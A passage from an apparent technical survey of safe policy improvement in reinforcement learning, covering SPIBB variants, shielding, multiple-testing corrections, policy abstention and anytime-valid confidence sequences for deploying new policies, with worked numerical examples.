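Nadjahi and colleagues proved two guarantees for the soft rule. The first covers a policy that changes only once, choosing actions by the baseline's own estimated values. The loss is at most εV/(1 − γ), and the margins contain no factor 2^|S|, because only the values of one fixed policy have to be accurate. By this formula, completely replacing the baseline's choices in the 25-state problem would take about 2.7 million records per pair, a twelfth of the SPIBB threshold. In the experiments, the single-change version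 was no safer and fell short of the best policy when data were plentiful. The second guarantee allows repeated changes but requires an extra assumption about how the margins of successive states relate. According to Wienhöft and colleagues, this assumption rarely holds.

Both groups also trained neural networks, which neither proof covers, to steer a simulated helicopter. Because the states are continuous, exact counts are impossible, so they replaced the count with a sum of similarities to recorded situations. With 10,000 recorded steps, an uncertified network had an average return of 0.22, and its worst 10% of runs averaged −1, the lowest possible score. SPIBB improved on the baseline's average at any N of 1 or more, and on its worst 10% at N of 8 or more. At its best setting, the soft method's worst 10% of runs beat the baseline's average.

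### Sharing data between transitions

The count N applies to each pair separately, which wastes data when the same cause affects many pairs. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. Petrik and colleagues used a similar kind of shared uncertainty in a battery-trading problem with 1,000 pairs. They knew how a battery charges, so they were uncertain only about how the energy price moved between ten levels.

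Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) generalized this in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*. The user marks which transitions share the same unknown probabilities, without needing to know their values, and the algorithm pools the records. If 50 state-action pairs share one slip probability and each has 20 records, each pair counts as having 1,000. The safety proof stays the same because the pooled records are repetitions of a single experiment.

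They also removed useless actions before looking at any data. For each action, they calculated the return if every chance event goes as well as possible and if every one goes as badly as possible. If an action's best case is worse than what the policy can secure in the worst case, no optimal policy uses it. A more precise method using a logic solver was impractical because one solver took six hours to decide that it could not remove a single pair from the grid problem, and another had not finished after twelve.

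Engelen and colleagues compared these methods with SPIBB on five problems, using 1,024 datasets of each size and N = 200. Pooling cut the data needed more than 100-fold on the grid and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing useless actions gave a similar gain in a taxi simulation and a version of Pac-Man. In the taxi problem, combining the two methods gave the largest improvement.

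But in the taxi, resource-gathering and rock-paper-scissors problems, the worst runs fell below the baseline, and they fell further with pooling than with ordinary SPIBB because one wrong estimate affects many state-action pairs. In rock-paper-scissors, raising N from 200 to 1,000 made the drop smaller and kept most of the reduction in data needed.

### Adding a shield against unsafe states

SPIBB certifies only the return, and it copies the baseline wherever data are thin, including any dangerous habits the baseline has. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield, which blocks actions that are too likely to end in an unsafe state. Their procedure runs as follows:

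1. Estimate each transition probability and put a Hoeffding margin around it, dividing δ = 0.1 among all the transitions.
2. For each action, calculate the chance of reaching a target state without entering an unsafe one, using the least favourable probabilities within the margins and assuming the safest actions afterwards.
3. Block the action if the chance of failure exceeds a limit, which was 1% for Pac-Man and 20% for the other problems.
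4. Remove the blocked actions from the baseline as well, and run SPIBB on the rest.

The user has to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are.

They ran 1,000 trials for each dataset size on four problems, the largest a Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states, with N set to 3 or 7. The shield improved both average and worst returns when data were scarce, and the returns of shielded and unshielded policies mostly converged with more data. In Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded policies trained on little data rarely fell in but also did not reach the goal, so their returns were just above zero.

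The shield raised reward here partly because every unsafe state carried a negative reward. In other tasks, it could block a high-reward action that carries only a small risk. Its limit also applies to each action separately and ignores risks already taken, so if a policy repeatedly takes small risks, its total risk over an episode can exceed 20%.

The formal guarantee is weak at these data sizes. The frozen lake has 64 states and 4 actions. If each move has three possible results, a state-action pair with three records gets a margin of about 1.27 on every probability, which is wider than the range from 0 to 1. A margin of 0.1 would take about 480 records per pair. The proof also assumes that every state has at least one action that passes. In states where none does, the experiments allowed the actions closest to passing, and the guarantee does not cover those cases.

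### What a hand-picked N still guarantees

The SPIBB theorem holds for any N, but a small N makes the guaranteed ζ very large. The table shows the loss that the theorems allow at δ = 0.05. The figures for the grid and the random problems come from the original formula and omit the estimated improvement, which would lower them by at most 1. Engelen and colleagues calculated the other three with the beta interval.

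| Problem | N | Loss the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, returns from 0 to 1 | 20 | 128 |
| Random problems, returns from 0 to 1 | 10 | 236 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 20 rounds | 200 | 41 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 20 rounds | 1,000 | 19 |
| Taxi | 200 | 2,895 |

Returns on the grid lie between 0 and 1, so a guarantee that the return falls by at most 128 rules out nothing. If a player wins or loses at most one point per round of rock-paper-scissors, two policies can differ by at most 40 over 20 rounds, so N = 200 guarantees nothing and N = 1,000 guarantees little. Engelen and colleagues point out that every drop they observed was within the allowed loss, but the limits were so wide that almost any result would have been.

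Whatever N is, the new policy never takes an action more often than the baseline does if that action has fewer than N records, and its return in the estimated model is at least the baseline's. Neither property guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, how the policy will perform in the real environment. The good results at N = 10 mean that errors were much smaller than the proof allows for, since the proof assumes that every estimate is wrong by its full margin, in the harmful direction, at every step. But these results are evidence only about the problems that the researchers simulated. The researchers could compare values of N because they knew the true environment, while a user with one dataset cannot tell which value would have been safe.

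Such a user can still certify the SPIBB policy by running the standard safety test on separate records. The importance weights grow more slowly than for a freely chosen policy, because the weight is exactly 1 in any state where the new policy copies the baseline completely.

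## Many candidate policies and several limits at once

A safety test on separate records certifies one policy, but a company often has thousands to choose from and several things to protect. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) describes a large consumer technology company that sends text messages to retain users. The company had 2,949 policies for choosing between two ways of messaging each user, and it wanted the one that retained the most users without raising the cost of messages by more than 50%. That cost was a guardrail, which is what companies call a measure that must not get worse, or not by more than a set amount.

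Testing 100 unsafe policies independently at δ = 0.05 each gives a 99.4% chance of certifying at least one of them, by the formula in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

### Three ways to keep the error at δ

With 1,000 candidates, the union bound tests each one at δ/1,000. Data splitting uses half of the records to choose one candidate and the other half to test it at the full δ. Fixed-order testing lists the candidates in advance from safest to riskiest, tests each at the full δ on all the records, and stops at the first failure.

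The table compares them at δ = 0.05. The last column covers the clinic example, where a policy gives the ambitious treatment with probability a, earns a reward of a, and may harm at most 5% of patients. Its values are based on the Clopper–Pearson bound with typical data, assuming the records measure each policy's harm rate as precisely as 1,000 cases under that policy would.

| Method | Hoeffding margin | Data needed for the same margin | Largest a certified |
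|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound over 1,000 candidates | × 1.82 | × 3.3 | 0.18 |
| One candidate, tested on half the data | × 1.41 | × 2 | 0.28 |
| Fixed order | × 1 | × 1 | 0.35 |

When there are few candidates, a union bound on all the data can give a narrower margin than splitting the data and testing on half. Under Hoeffding's bound, the two margins are equal when the number of candidates is 1/δ, which is 20 at δ = 0.05 and 1,000 at δ = 0.001. With a normal approximation at δ = 0.05, they are equal at only five candidates, because dividing δ among the candidates widens the normal margin by a larger factor.

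The table makes data splitting look better than it is, because it assumes that the clinic picks a candidate that can pass. The clinic chooses using only half of the records, so it may pick the wrong one. The union bound avoids this risk because it lets the clinic deploy the best candidate that passes.

### Why a fixed order needs no correction

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, use fixed-order testing to set the thresholds of machine learning models. The proof that it is valid is short:

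1. Call the first unsafe policy in the list U. In the clinic, U is the first policy with a above 0.5.
2. Every policy before U is safe, so certifying those policies is not an error.
3. The procedure can certify an unsafe policy only if it reaches U and U passes.
4. U passes its test with probability at most δ, so the whole procedure makes an error with probability at most δ.

If the list contains no unsafe policy, no error is possible. The proof requires U's place in the list to be independent of the test data, so the clinic has to write the list before looking at that data. The list doesn't have to run from safe to bold. Any order fixed in advance keeps the error at δ, but a bad order certifies very little.

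Suppose one of ten candidates is better than the limit by three standard errors, and the other nine are exactly at the limit. If the good candidate is first in the list, it passes 91% of the time. If it is second, it passes at most 5% of the time, because the procedure reaches it only if the first candidate passes, which has a 5% chance. With the union bound, the good candidate passes 66% of the time wherever it is in the list.

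Even with a well-ordered list, testing can stop early by bad luck. If 20 safe candidates each have an independent 95% chance of passing, the procedure reaches the end of the list only 36% of the time. The chance of stopping early is much smaller when neighbouring candidates are nearly the same policy, because their test results then depend on the same records.

Fixed-order testing works best when risk rises steadily along the list of candidates. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022), for example, describes a system that starts with very short lists of recommendations, which almost certainly keep the share of unwanted items below a limit, and lengthens them until a test fails.

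When the best starting point is unclear, Angelopoulos and colleagues start at several places in the list and divide δ among the starts. At δ = 0.05, using twenty starts widens Hoeffding's margin by a factor of 1.41, as much as halving the data would. Another version gives each candidate a share of δ, and when a candidate passes, its share moves to its neighbours. They tried this on an image classifier with two limits and about a million possible settings, using 8,000 images. A union bound would have divided δ by about a million. At δ = 10%, their procedure broke a limit in 10% of runs, the most that δ allows.

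### Several limits need more data but not a smaller δ

A policy that must meet several limits is unsafe if it breaks any one of them. To be deployed, an unsafe policy has to pass the test for a limit it breaks, which happens with probability at most δ. Each limit's test can therefore use the full δ. With 1,000 candidates and two limits, the union bound divides δ by 1,000 rather than 2,000.

A correction is necessary when any one of several results is enough for a decision. A company that deploys whichever candidate passes has to correct for the number of candidates. A company also has to correct if it launches a product change when any one of several success measures improves, or stops an experiment when any measure gets worse. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) calls the habit of including guardrails in the correction "widespread and unnecessary" for launch decisions.

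The insulin calculation, which halved δ to certify both less harm and more reward, was therefore stricter than it needed to be for deciding whether to switch policies. Halving δ is necessary only if the doctor wants both bounds to hold at the same time.

Guardrails do make a good policy harder to certify, since it has to pass every test. If a safe policy has an independent 90% chance of passing each of ten guardrails, it passes all ten only 35% of the time. The number of records a test needs is roughly proportional to

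(z for δ + z for the chance of passing)²

At δ = 0.05, it takes 84% more data to raise the chance of passing each guardrail to 99%, which brings the chance of passing all ten back to about 90%. Also dividing δ by ten would bring the increase to 181%. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) proves that a decision rule can limit both wrong launches and missed ones if it tests every guardrail at the full error level and plans the sample size for all the tests together.

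### Testing a few candidates from a small split

The 2015 improvement algorithm of Thomas and colleagues uses a fifth of the data to pick a single candidate to test. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same split but tests several candidates at once. Its policies treat everyone whose score, such as age or predicted benefit, is above a cutoff. The method starts with the cutoff most likely to pass, then adds riskier ones as long as every predicted lower bound stays above zero.

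Cutoffs that are close together treat mostly the same people, so their estimates are correlated. The method simulates this correlation to find the smallest valid correction. With ten candidates at δ = 0.05, the margin ranges from 1.65 standard errors if the candidates are identical to about 2.57 if they are independent.

The method also directly estimates the difference between the new and old policies. A person whom both policies treat the same way contributes zero to this difference and so adds no noise. A statistical model of the outcomes removes some of the remaining noise.

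At δ = 0.05, the new method certified improvements more than twice as often as the 2015 algorithm with a t-test did on two simulated problems, and about 50% more often on data from a French trial of job counselling with 33,797 unemployed people. The 2015 algorithm with an exact bound never certified anything, although at least half of the candidates were better than the baseline. A version of the new method that tests only one cutoff had similar gains, which means much of the improvement came from the better estimates and not from testing several candidates.

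### Choosing and testing on the same records

Data splitting works badly when the differences between policies are small compared with the noise, as they were for the text messages. Even with 13,000 records, some policies were less than a hundredth of a standard error from a limit. A policy that looked safe on one part of the data often failed on the other.

SNPL uses all the records both to choose a policy and to test it. The justification comes from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without revealing whether any one person is in the data. A selection method is ε-stable if replacing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A choice that hardly depends on any single record can't have adapted much to chance patterns, so a test on the same records needs only a small correction.

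The method runs as follows:

1. Go through the policies one by one. For each, calculate a lower bound on how far it stays within every limit, and take the worst of these.
2. Add random noise to that number and compare it with a threshold of zero that also has noise added. Keep the policy if its number is higher.
3. Stop after keeping ten policies.
4. Recalculate the bounds of the ten without noise, at a stricter failure probability δ′. Among the policies that pass, deploy the one with the highest estimated reward.

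The stricter level is

δ′ = (δ − β) × exp( −nε²/2 − ε√( n ln(2/β)/2 ) )

where n is the number of records and β is any number between 0 and δ, chosen to make δ′ as large as possible. Cho and colleagues set ε = 0.1/√n, which makes n cancel. At their δ of 0.1, the best β gives δ′ = 0.081, so reusing the data costs about a fifth of the error allowance.

The larger drawback is that the final bounds must cover ten policies. The table shows the number of records each method needs for the same margin, calculated from the paper's exact bound with two limits.

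| Method | Records needed, relative to testing one policy on all the data |
|---|---|
| Choose on 25%, test on 75% | 1.3 |
| SNPL, ten policies kept | 1.7 |
| Choose on 50%, test on 50% | 2.0 |
| Union bound over 2,949 policies | 3.3 |

Choosing on 25% of the data gives a narrower margin than SNPL, but it has only one chance to find a policy that passes.

In 300 simulated runs on the text-message data with exact bounds and 12,000 records, SNPL certified a policy in 99.3% of runs, compared with 34% for the best of the other methods. Its average gain in user retention was 150% higher. With approximate bounds and 1,000 records, it certified a policy about 50% more often than the best alternative. With approximate bounds and 4,000 records, the union bound had a larger average gain than SNPL because it could choose from all the policies.

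SNPL and the union bound never certified an unsafe policy in these runs. Data splitting with approximate bounds certified some when there were 500 records or fewer. In the worst setting, 44% of the policies it certified were unsafe. That setting used three quarters of the records for choosing policies, which left at most 125 for the test.

A second experiment, with larger differences between policies, reversed the result. It used 1,000 records, δ = 0.1 and approximate bounds.

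| Method | 2,500 policies: certified | 2,500 policies: average gain | 500 policies: certified | 500 policies: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose on 25%, test on 75% | 51% | 0.051 | 47% | 0.046 |
| Union bound | 54% | 0.036 | 63% | 0.050 |
| SNPL | 20% | 0.024 | 19% | 0.021 |

The size of the added noise helps explain the difference. By the paper's formulas, the noise on each policy's bound is typically about 29 with 12,000 records, while the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Noise that large hides any difference between policies, so the ten that SNPL keeps are close to a random draw. The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, so reducing it to 0.01 would take about 100 billion records.

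A random draw worked well for the text messages because the company had already used most of its 1.2 million records to build the list, so most policies on it balanced retention and cost well. A company in that position could get almost the same result by drawing ten policies at random before looking at the test data and dividing δ among them. A random draw does badly when many policies on the list are poor.

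### Falling back only in the uncertain cases

All these methods either replace the baseline with a candidate or keep it for everyone. *Policy Learning with Abstention* divides the cases instead. It assumes a choice between two treatments, and its safe version works as follows:

1. Set aside test records and divide the rest in two.
2. On one part, find the policy with the best estimated result, together with all the policies that do nearly as well.
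3. For each of these near-best policies, make a version that abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one.
4. On the other part, choose the version with the highest score. An abstention scores the average result of the two treatments plus a small bonus.
5. Replace every abstention with the baseline's choice, and test the combined policy against the baseline on the records set aside.

If several near-best policies all treat a patient the same way, the evidence for that choice is strong. Otherwise, the data are inconclusive and the patient gets the baseline treatment.

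A higher bonus makes abstaining more attractive. The experiments used five bonuses from 0 to 0.20, tested the resulting policies in that order at δ/5 each, and deployed the first to pass. Dividing δ = 0.05 by five doubles the data needed for the same margin. Testing in a fixed order from the highest bonus down, and stopping at the first failure, would avoid the need to divide δ. But if the policy with the highest bonus abstains for everyone, it is identical to the baseline, so it can't show an improvement and testing stops before reaching the other policies.

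The paper also proves that the abstaining policy's loss relative to the best policy that never abstains shrinks at a rate of 1/n, compared with 1/√n for ordinary learning. This result counts the bonus as real reward and does not show how much the certified policy gains over the baseline. The safety guarantee comes entirely from the test.

The experiments compared the method with two variants of the 2015 improvement algorithm, one with exact bounds and one with a t-test. They also included a direct method, which finds the policy with the best estimated result and tests it once. The simulated patients differed in five characteristics, and the treatment helped some of them and harmed others. The researchers varied the gap between the baseline and the best policy, the amount of noise, and the number of records from 200 to 5,000.

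With 1,000 records or more, the abstaining method was ahead on both measures of performance at every gap:

- **Rate of improvement:** it deployed a policy better than the baseline more often than any other method.
- **Value gained:** the policies it deployed also had the largest average gain.
- **Rate of mistakes:** it deployed a policy worse than the baseline in at most 5% of runs, as δ = 0.05 requires.

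The abstaining method kept its lead in the rate of improvement as the noise increased, with a rate of mistakes similar to the other methods'. With 500 records or fewer, the direct method did better. The abstaining method divides its training records in two and its δ by five, which hurts its performance when there are few records.

A calculation shows why a partial change is easier to certify. Suppose a website has two equally common kinds of visitor, and its baseline shows everyone the old page. A new page raises the success rate from 45% to 55% for the first kind and lowers it from 52% to 48% for the second. The website has 3,000 test records from visitors who were shown one of the two pages at random, and it uses a normal approximation at δ = 0.05.

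| Policy | True gain | Standard deviation per record | Chance of passing | Records for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New page for everyone | 0.03 | 1.41 | 31% | 6,000 |
| New page for the first kind only | 0.05 | 1.00 | 86% | 1,100 |

The partial policy has a larger gain because it leaves out the visitors whom the new page serves badly. It also has less noise because the second kind of visitor sees the old page under both policies and contributes nothing to the difference. Even at δ/5, it would pass 66% of the time.

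The less noisy test can be worth having even when the new page helps everyone. If the page raised the success rate of the second kind of visitor by 0.01, the best policy would be to show it to all visitors. That policy would pass 69% of the time, for an expected gain of 0.038, while the partial policy's expected gain would still be 0.043. If the page raised that success rate by 0.05, the full policy would pass 90% of the time and its expected gain would be 0.067, so deferring would be worse.

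In the price formula, partial fallback lowers the fallback rate and usually widens the gap between the best safe policy and the candidate that passes. SPIBB makes the same tradeoff when it copies the baseline for rarely tried actions. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2025) goes further and lets the new policy differ from the old one only where the records contain many examples. Its guarantee depends on the counts of those frequently seen state-action pairs, not on the total number of pairs, so adding states that rarely appear in the records does not weaken it.

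## Upgrading a live recommendation system: testing again and again

The tests described so far are run once on a fixed set of records. A live recommendation system keeps producing records, so its operators will want to collect more data and test again when a promising candidate narrowly fails. Each extra test gives an unsafe candidate another chance to pass by luck.

### Why a second look breaks the guarantee

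An ordinary 95% lower bound holds with 95% probability at a single sample size fixed in advance. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) describes how companies lose that guarantee. When a new policy looks better, but not significantly better, the company gathers more data and recalculates the bound. The sample size then depends on the results, so the 95% guarantee no longer applies.

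Suppose a candidate is exactly at the limit and the company uses a normal approximation at δ = 0.05. A single test passes the candidate 5% of the time. If the company tests again after doubling the records, the chance that at least one test passes the candidate is about 8%. With ten equally spaced tests, the chance is about 17%, and a company that never stops testing will eventually pass the candidate.

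A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that satisfies

Pr( every interval in the series contains the true value ) ≥ 1 − δ

The company can then look whenever it likes and stop for any reason, because the probability covers all the looks together.

### What Daedalus spends over many rounds

Daedalus, the repeated version of the 2015 improvement algorithm, has no such protection, because it tests a candidate at the full δ in every round. If the candidate passes and looks better than every policy certified so far, the algorithm adds it to the list of certified policies and clears the test records. Otherwise it keeps the test records for the next round.

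The total error over k rounds can therefore reach kδ. The 2015 paper gave 2δ, which Thomas corrected in 2017 after Dohyun Kim pointed out the mistake. The correct figure was already in Thomas's dissertation. Thomas left open whether the smaller figure 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ also holds, because the rounds share search records and are not independent.

On Mountain Car, Daedalus collected 50 episodes per round for up to 900 episodes, or 18 rounds. At δ = 0.05, the total error allowed is 10% under the original formula and 90% under the corrected one, and it would be 60% under the unproved one. To keep the total at 5%, each round would have to use δ/18, which takes about 1.8 times as many test episodes by the truncated bound's formula.

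The observed error rate was far below these totals, partly because the limit stayed at the first policy's return. As the policies improved, a candidate had to be much worse than the current policy to fall below that limit. Daedalus can therefore replace a good policy with a somewhat worse one without violating its guarantee.

The experiments ran a variant that never empties the test records. Those records influence which policies the system runs, and so which candidates it later proposes. Using the same records to help test those candidates introduces a small bias, which Thomas and colleagues accepted because the test set keeps growing. With the exact bound, the variant is strictly safe only until the policy first changes.

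### What each correction costs at 10,000 records

Suppose a recommendation system scores a candidate policy's choice in the background on every request while the old policy continues to serve users. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and δ is 0.05. Using the union bound, the operators can correct for repeated testing in three simple ways. They can plan ten tests at δ/10 each, test after every request up to 10,000 at δ/10,000 each, or test indefinitely using δ/(t(t + 1)) at request t, since these amounts add up to δ over all t.

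All three waste some of the error allowance. The union bound assumes that errors never coincide, but successive tests share most of their records and tend to go wrong together. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, divide time into stretches, each twice as long as the one before, and apply the union bound to the stretches instead of the tests. By 10,000 records there are only about 14 stretches. For values between 0 and 1, their formula becomes

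margin = 0.85 × √( ( ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(5.2/δ) ) / t )

The double logarithm grows slowly, from 2.3 at 10,000 records to 2.7 at a million. Howard and colleagues call this bound the stitched bound. They also give a mixture bound, which the user can tune to be tightest near an expected sample size, and a simpler straight-line bound.

The table compares the corrections. The third column shows when a candidate whose true score is 0.05 above the limit would pass on typical data.

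| Correction | Margin at 10,000 records | Records until a lead of 0.05 passes | Margin at 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned test | 0.012 | 10,000 | not valid |
| Ten planned tests, union bound | 0.016 | 2,000 | not valid |
| A test at every record up to 10,000 | 0.025 | 2,400 | not valid |
| δ/(t(t + 1)), no end date | 0.033 | 3,900 | 0.011 |
| Stitched bound | 0.020 | 1,600 | 0.0065 |
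| Mixture bound tuned to 10,000 | 0.014 | 1,200 | 0.0047 |
| Straight-line bound tuned to 10,000 | 0.012 | 1,400 | 0.0067 |

At the 10,000th record, the union bound gives a smaller margin than the stitched bound for up to about 170 planned tests. It gives a smaller margin than the mixture bound only for one or two.

The straight-line bound allows tests at any time, and its margin at 10,000 records is the same as that of a single test there. So repeated testing need not widen the margin at one chosen sample size. At other sizes the margin is wider than that of a single test at the same size, and it never falls below 0.006 however many records arrive.

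Testing early also reduces the reward lost while the old policy stays in place. If the candidate's lead is 0.05, the system loses 500 successes with one planned test at 10,000 records, 100 with ten planned tests, and 60 with the mixture bound. A single planned test is better only if the operators guess the lead well. For example, a candidate with a lead of 0.013 would pass the single test at 10,000 records and the mixture bound at about 11,300.

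Howard and colleagues recommend the mixture bound for most practical work, because few experiments run more than a hundred times longer than their earliest possible stopping point. Tuning the bound takes only a rough guess of the sample size. At 95% confidence, the margin for their two-sided version is 3.0 standard errors at the tuned sample size and 3.6 at a hundred times that size.

A company that knows when it must stop testing can get a still tighter bound if it accepts a large-sample approximation. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, derive bounds that hold only between a first and a last sample size. For outcomes with a standard deviation of 0.5 and continuous testing from 1,000 to 10,000 records, one of their bounds has a margin of 0.0098 at 10,000 records, compared with 0.0082 for a single normal test. The same bound is much wider at 1,000 records, with a margin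 of about 0.098.

In their simulations, a few planned tests were slightly more likely than continuous testing to detect a real improvement by the deadline, but continuous testing detected it sooner on average. In an experiment with six treatments, they could separate the best two treatments after about 800 of 1,500 people, while bounds with no end date never separated them. The guarantee is approximate, and some of their 95% bounds contained the true value slightly less than 95% of the time.

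### A sceptic who bets against a value

The tightest confidence sequences for bounded measurements come from an imaginary betting game. To test whether the true average is v, a sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against v on each new record X:

new wealth = old wealth × ( 1 + λ(X − v) )

The sceptic chooses the bet λ before seeing X and keeps it small enough that wealth can't become negative. A positive λ increases wealth when records are above v.

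If v is the true average, X − v is zero on average, so the sceptic's expected wealth after the next record equals their present wealth, whatever they bet. This makes the sceptic's wealth a martingale. The sceptic may get lucky, but no betting strategy makes a profit on average.

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) traces the next step to Jean Ville, who proved in 1939 that

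Pr( wealth ever reaches 1/δ ) ≤ δ

To see why, suppose the sceptic stops as soon as wealth reaches 20. Stopping early can't make a fair game profitable, so expected wealth is still at most 1. If the sceptic reaches 20 with probability c, then 20c is at most 1, so c is at most 5%. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes Ville's inequality as a version of Markov's inequality that holds over all times at once. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large.

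The confidence sequence comes from running one game for each possible value v of the true average and rejecting v if the wealth in its game ever reaches 1/δ. In the game for the true average, this happens with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ the procedure never rejects the true average, and rejected values can stay rejected.

Suppose a helpdesk tries a new fix and will adopt it if its success rate is above 0.5. The first two attempts succeed, the third fails and the next eight succeed. With λ = 1, each success multiplies the wealth by 2 − v and each failure by 1 − v.

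| Value v | After 1 record | After 3 | After 6 | After 9 | After 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 25.8 | 66.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 12.8 | 28.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 11.6 |

At δ = 0.05 the threshold is 20. The helpdesk can reject 0.4 after nine records and 0.5 after eleven, so the fix passes at the eleventh record, with a lower bound of 0.54. A single exact test planned for eleven records would have given a lower bound of 0.64. The helpdesk's bound is lower because its method lets it check the results after every record.

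The guarantee holds for any bets, but the interval's width depends on them. With λ = 0.1, the wealth against 0.5 would be only 1.5 after eleven records. With λ = 1.9, one failure would divide it by 20.

A sensible strategy is to learn the bet from the data. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) does this for yes-or-no outcomes. Before each record, the strategy estimates the success rate as (successes + ½)/(records + 1). It bets so that a success multiplies the wealth by estimate/v and a failure by (1 − estimate)/(1 − v). On the helpdesk's records, the wealth against 0.5 is 16.4 after eleven records and would reach 28.7 with one more success. The strategy takes one more record than the fixed bet, but the helpdesk doesn't have to guess λ.

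### Clearing a new policy without running it

Karampatziakis and colleagues applied the betting method to what they call gated deployment. The company keeps serving users with the old policy and uses only the records from that policy to compute a confidence sequence for the new policy's return minus the old policy's. It deploys the new policy as soon as the whole interval is above zero and discards it if the whole interval falls below zero.

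With w for the importance weight, r for the reward and d for the difference under test, each record multiplies the sceptic's wealth by

1 + λ₁(w − 1) + λ₂(wr − r − d)

The λ₂ bet is on the difference between wr, which estimates the new policy's reward, and r, the old policy's reward. The λ₁ bet uses the fact that importance weights average exactly 1 in expectation. If the weights in the records happen to be high, the weighted rewards are probably high too, and the λ₁ bet lets the sceptic correct for that.

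The experiment used images of handwritten digits, not a real recommendation system. Each image stood in for a user, the policy "recommended" one of ten digits, and the reward was 1 for the right digit. The old policy was a linear classifier, and the new one was a more flexible classifier that was right about 94% of the time. The old policy gave every digit a probability of at least 1%, which kept the weights at 100 or less.

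The confidence sequence, averaged over five runs at δ = 0.01, cleared the new policy after 657 records. The true difference in reward was about 0.17. A live comparison with a similar betting method reached the same conclusion after 440 records, 220 from each policy, but it showed the new policy's choices to users before anyone knew whether they were good.

At the measured difference of 0.17, waiting for 657 records loses about 112 correct answers that the new policy would have given, and the live comparison loses about 37. If the new policy had been worse by 0.17, the live comparison would still have lost about 37 and gated deployment none. Counting errors alone, the live comparison is the better choice whenever a new policy has more than about a one in three chance of being better by this much. Gated deployment makes sense when new policies are usually worse, or when harming a user with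 an untested policy matters more than missing an improvement for another.

Collecting the records also reduced performance, because one image in ten received a random digit so that the old policy's data could be used to evaluate other choices. By a rough calculation, this randomness accounts for about 0.07 of the 0.17 gap. A company whose old policy makes no random choices would face a smaller gap, but it would have to add randomness before it could use the method.

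To check the guarantee, Karampatziakis and colleagues simulated 1,000 sequences of 100,000 records, each sequence with a different distribution and weights up to 100. At 95% confidence, the full method's coverage started above 95% and approached it as records accumulated, so the method used nearly all of its 5% error allowance. Without the λ₁ bet, coverage stayed higher than necessary. The truncated bound from 2015 used almost none of its error allowance.

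They compared interval widths over 500,000 records in four simulated problems. The full method gave narrower intervals than the version without λ₁. A slower version that placed a separate bet for each of 200 values of the return gave even narrower intervals, but the difference was clear only on the hardest problem, and it took 10,440 seconds, compared with 32 for the full method. A large-sample interval that holds at only one sample size was the narrowest of all.

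Adding a model that predicts rewards greatly improved the lower bound and somewhat worsened the upper one. Splitting the sceptic's starting wealth between a game with the predictions and a game without them kept the better of the two bounds. Because the lower bound determines when the company can deploy, a good prediction model shortens the wait.

### When the system keeps learning

Most live recommendation systems learn continuously, so the policy that produces the records keeps changing. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends the betting method to such data. The system's policy may change after every record, as long as it gives some probability to every action the candidate policy might take. This rules out learning algorithms that always pick the action with the highest optimistic estimate.

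Their bounds also don't require a known maximum weight. In one of their examples, a trial gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Nearly all the weights for treated patients are 5, but the largest is 1,000. The small high-risk group makes a bound that depends on the largest weight very wide, while theirs depends on the observed variation. With a single planned sample size at 90% confidence, their betting interval was also clearly narrower than the truncated bound of Thomas and colleagues.

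The betting method assumes that a policy's return stays constant. In a simulation where the return changed abruptly after 1,000 records, the betting bound no longer contained the true value. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore provide a second bound, on the average return so far, that remains valid however the return changes. But a candidate that was much better last month and is slightly worse today can still have a higher average, so a company with fast-changing users would have to restart the sequence regularly and accept wider margins.

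Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, uses these bounds to find the best of several policies. Each of m policies gets its own confidence sequence at δ/m, and a policy drops out when its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound. With probability 1 − δ, the best policy never drops out. The number of records needed to leave only the best grows roughly as

( ln m + ln ln(1/gap) ) / gap²

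where gap is the difference between the best policy and the runner-up. Halving the gap takes about four times as many records, while adding more policies costs little.

Molitor compared the sequential method with a study sized to have a 90% chance of finding the best policy if the gap was as planned. When the true gap was 25% larger than planned, the sequential method needed about 20% fewer records on average. When the gap was two to three times larger, the method needed 60% to 80% fewer.

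Molitor also reanalysed an experiment on 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria, which compared seven ways of reducing the spread of misinformation with doing nothing. Two of the seven, including a training video, were eliminated after about 1,000 users. The option of doing nothing was eliminated after about 13,000, and three methods remained at the end.

Once a company's baseline drops off the list, some policy has been certified as better, and the company can deploy that policy without waiting to learn which of the remaining ones is best. Waiting for a single winner here would have taken more than 15,292 records.

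### A hundred steps in one episode

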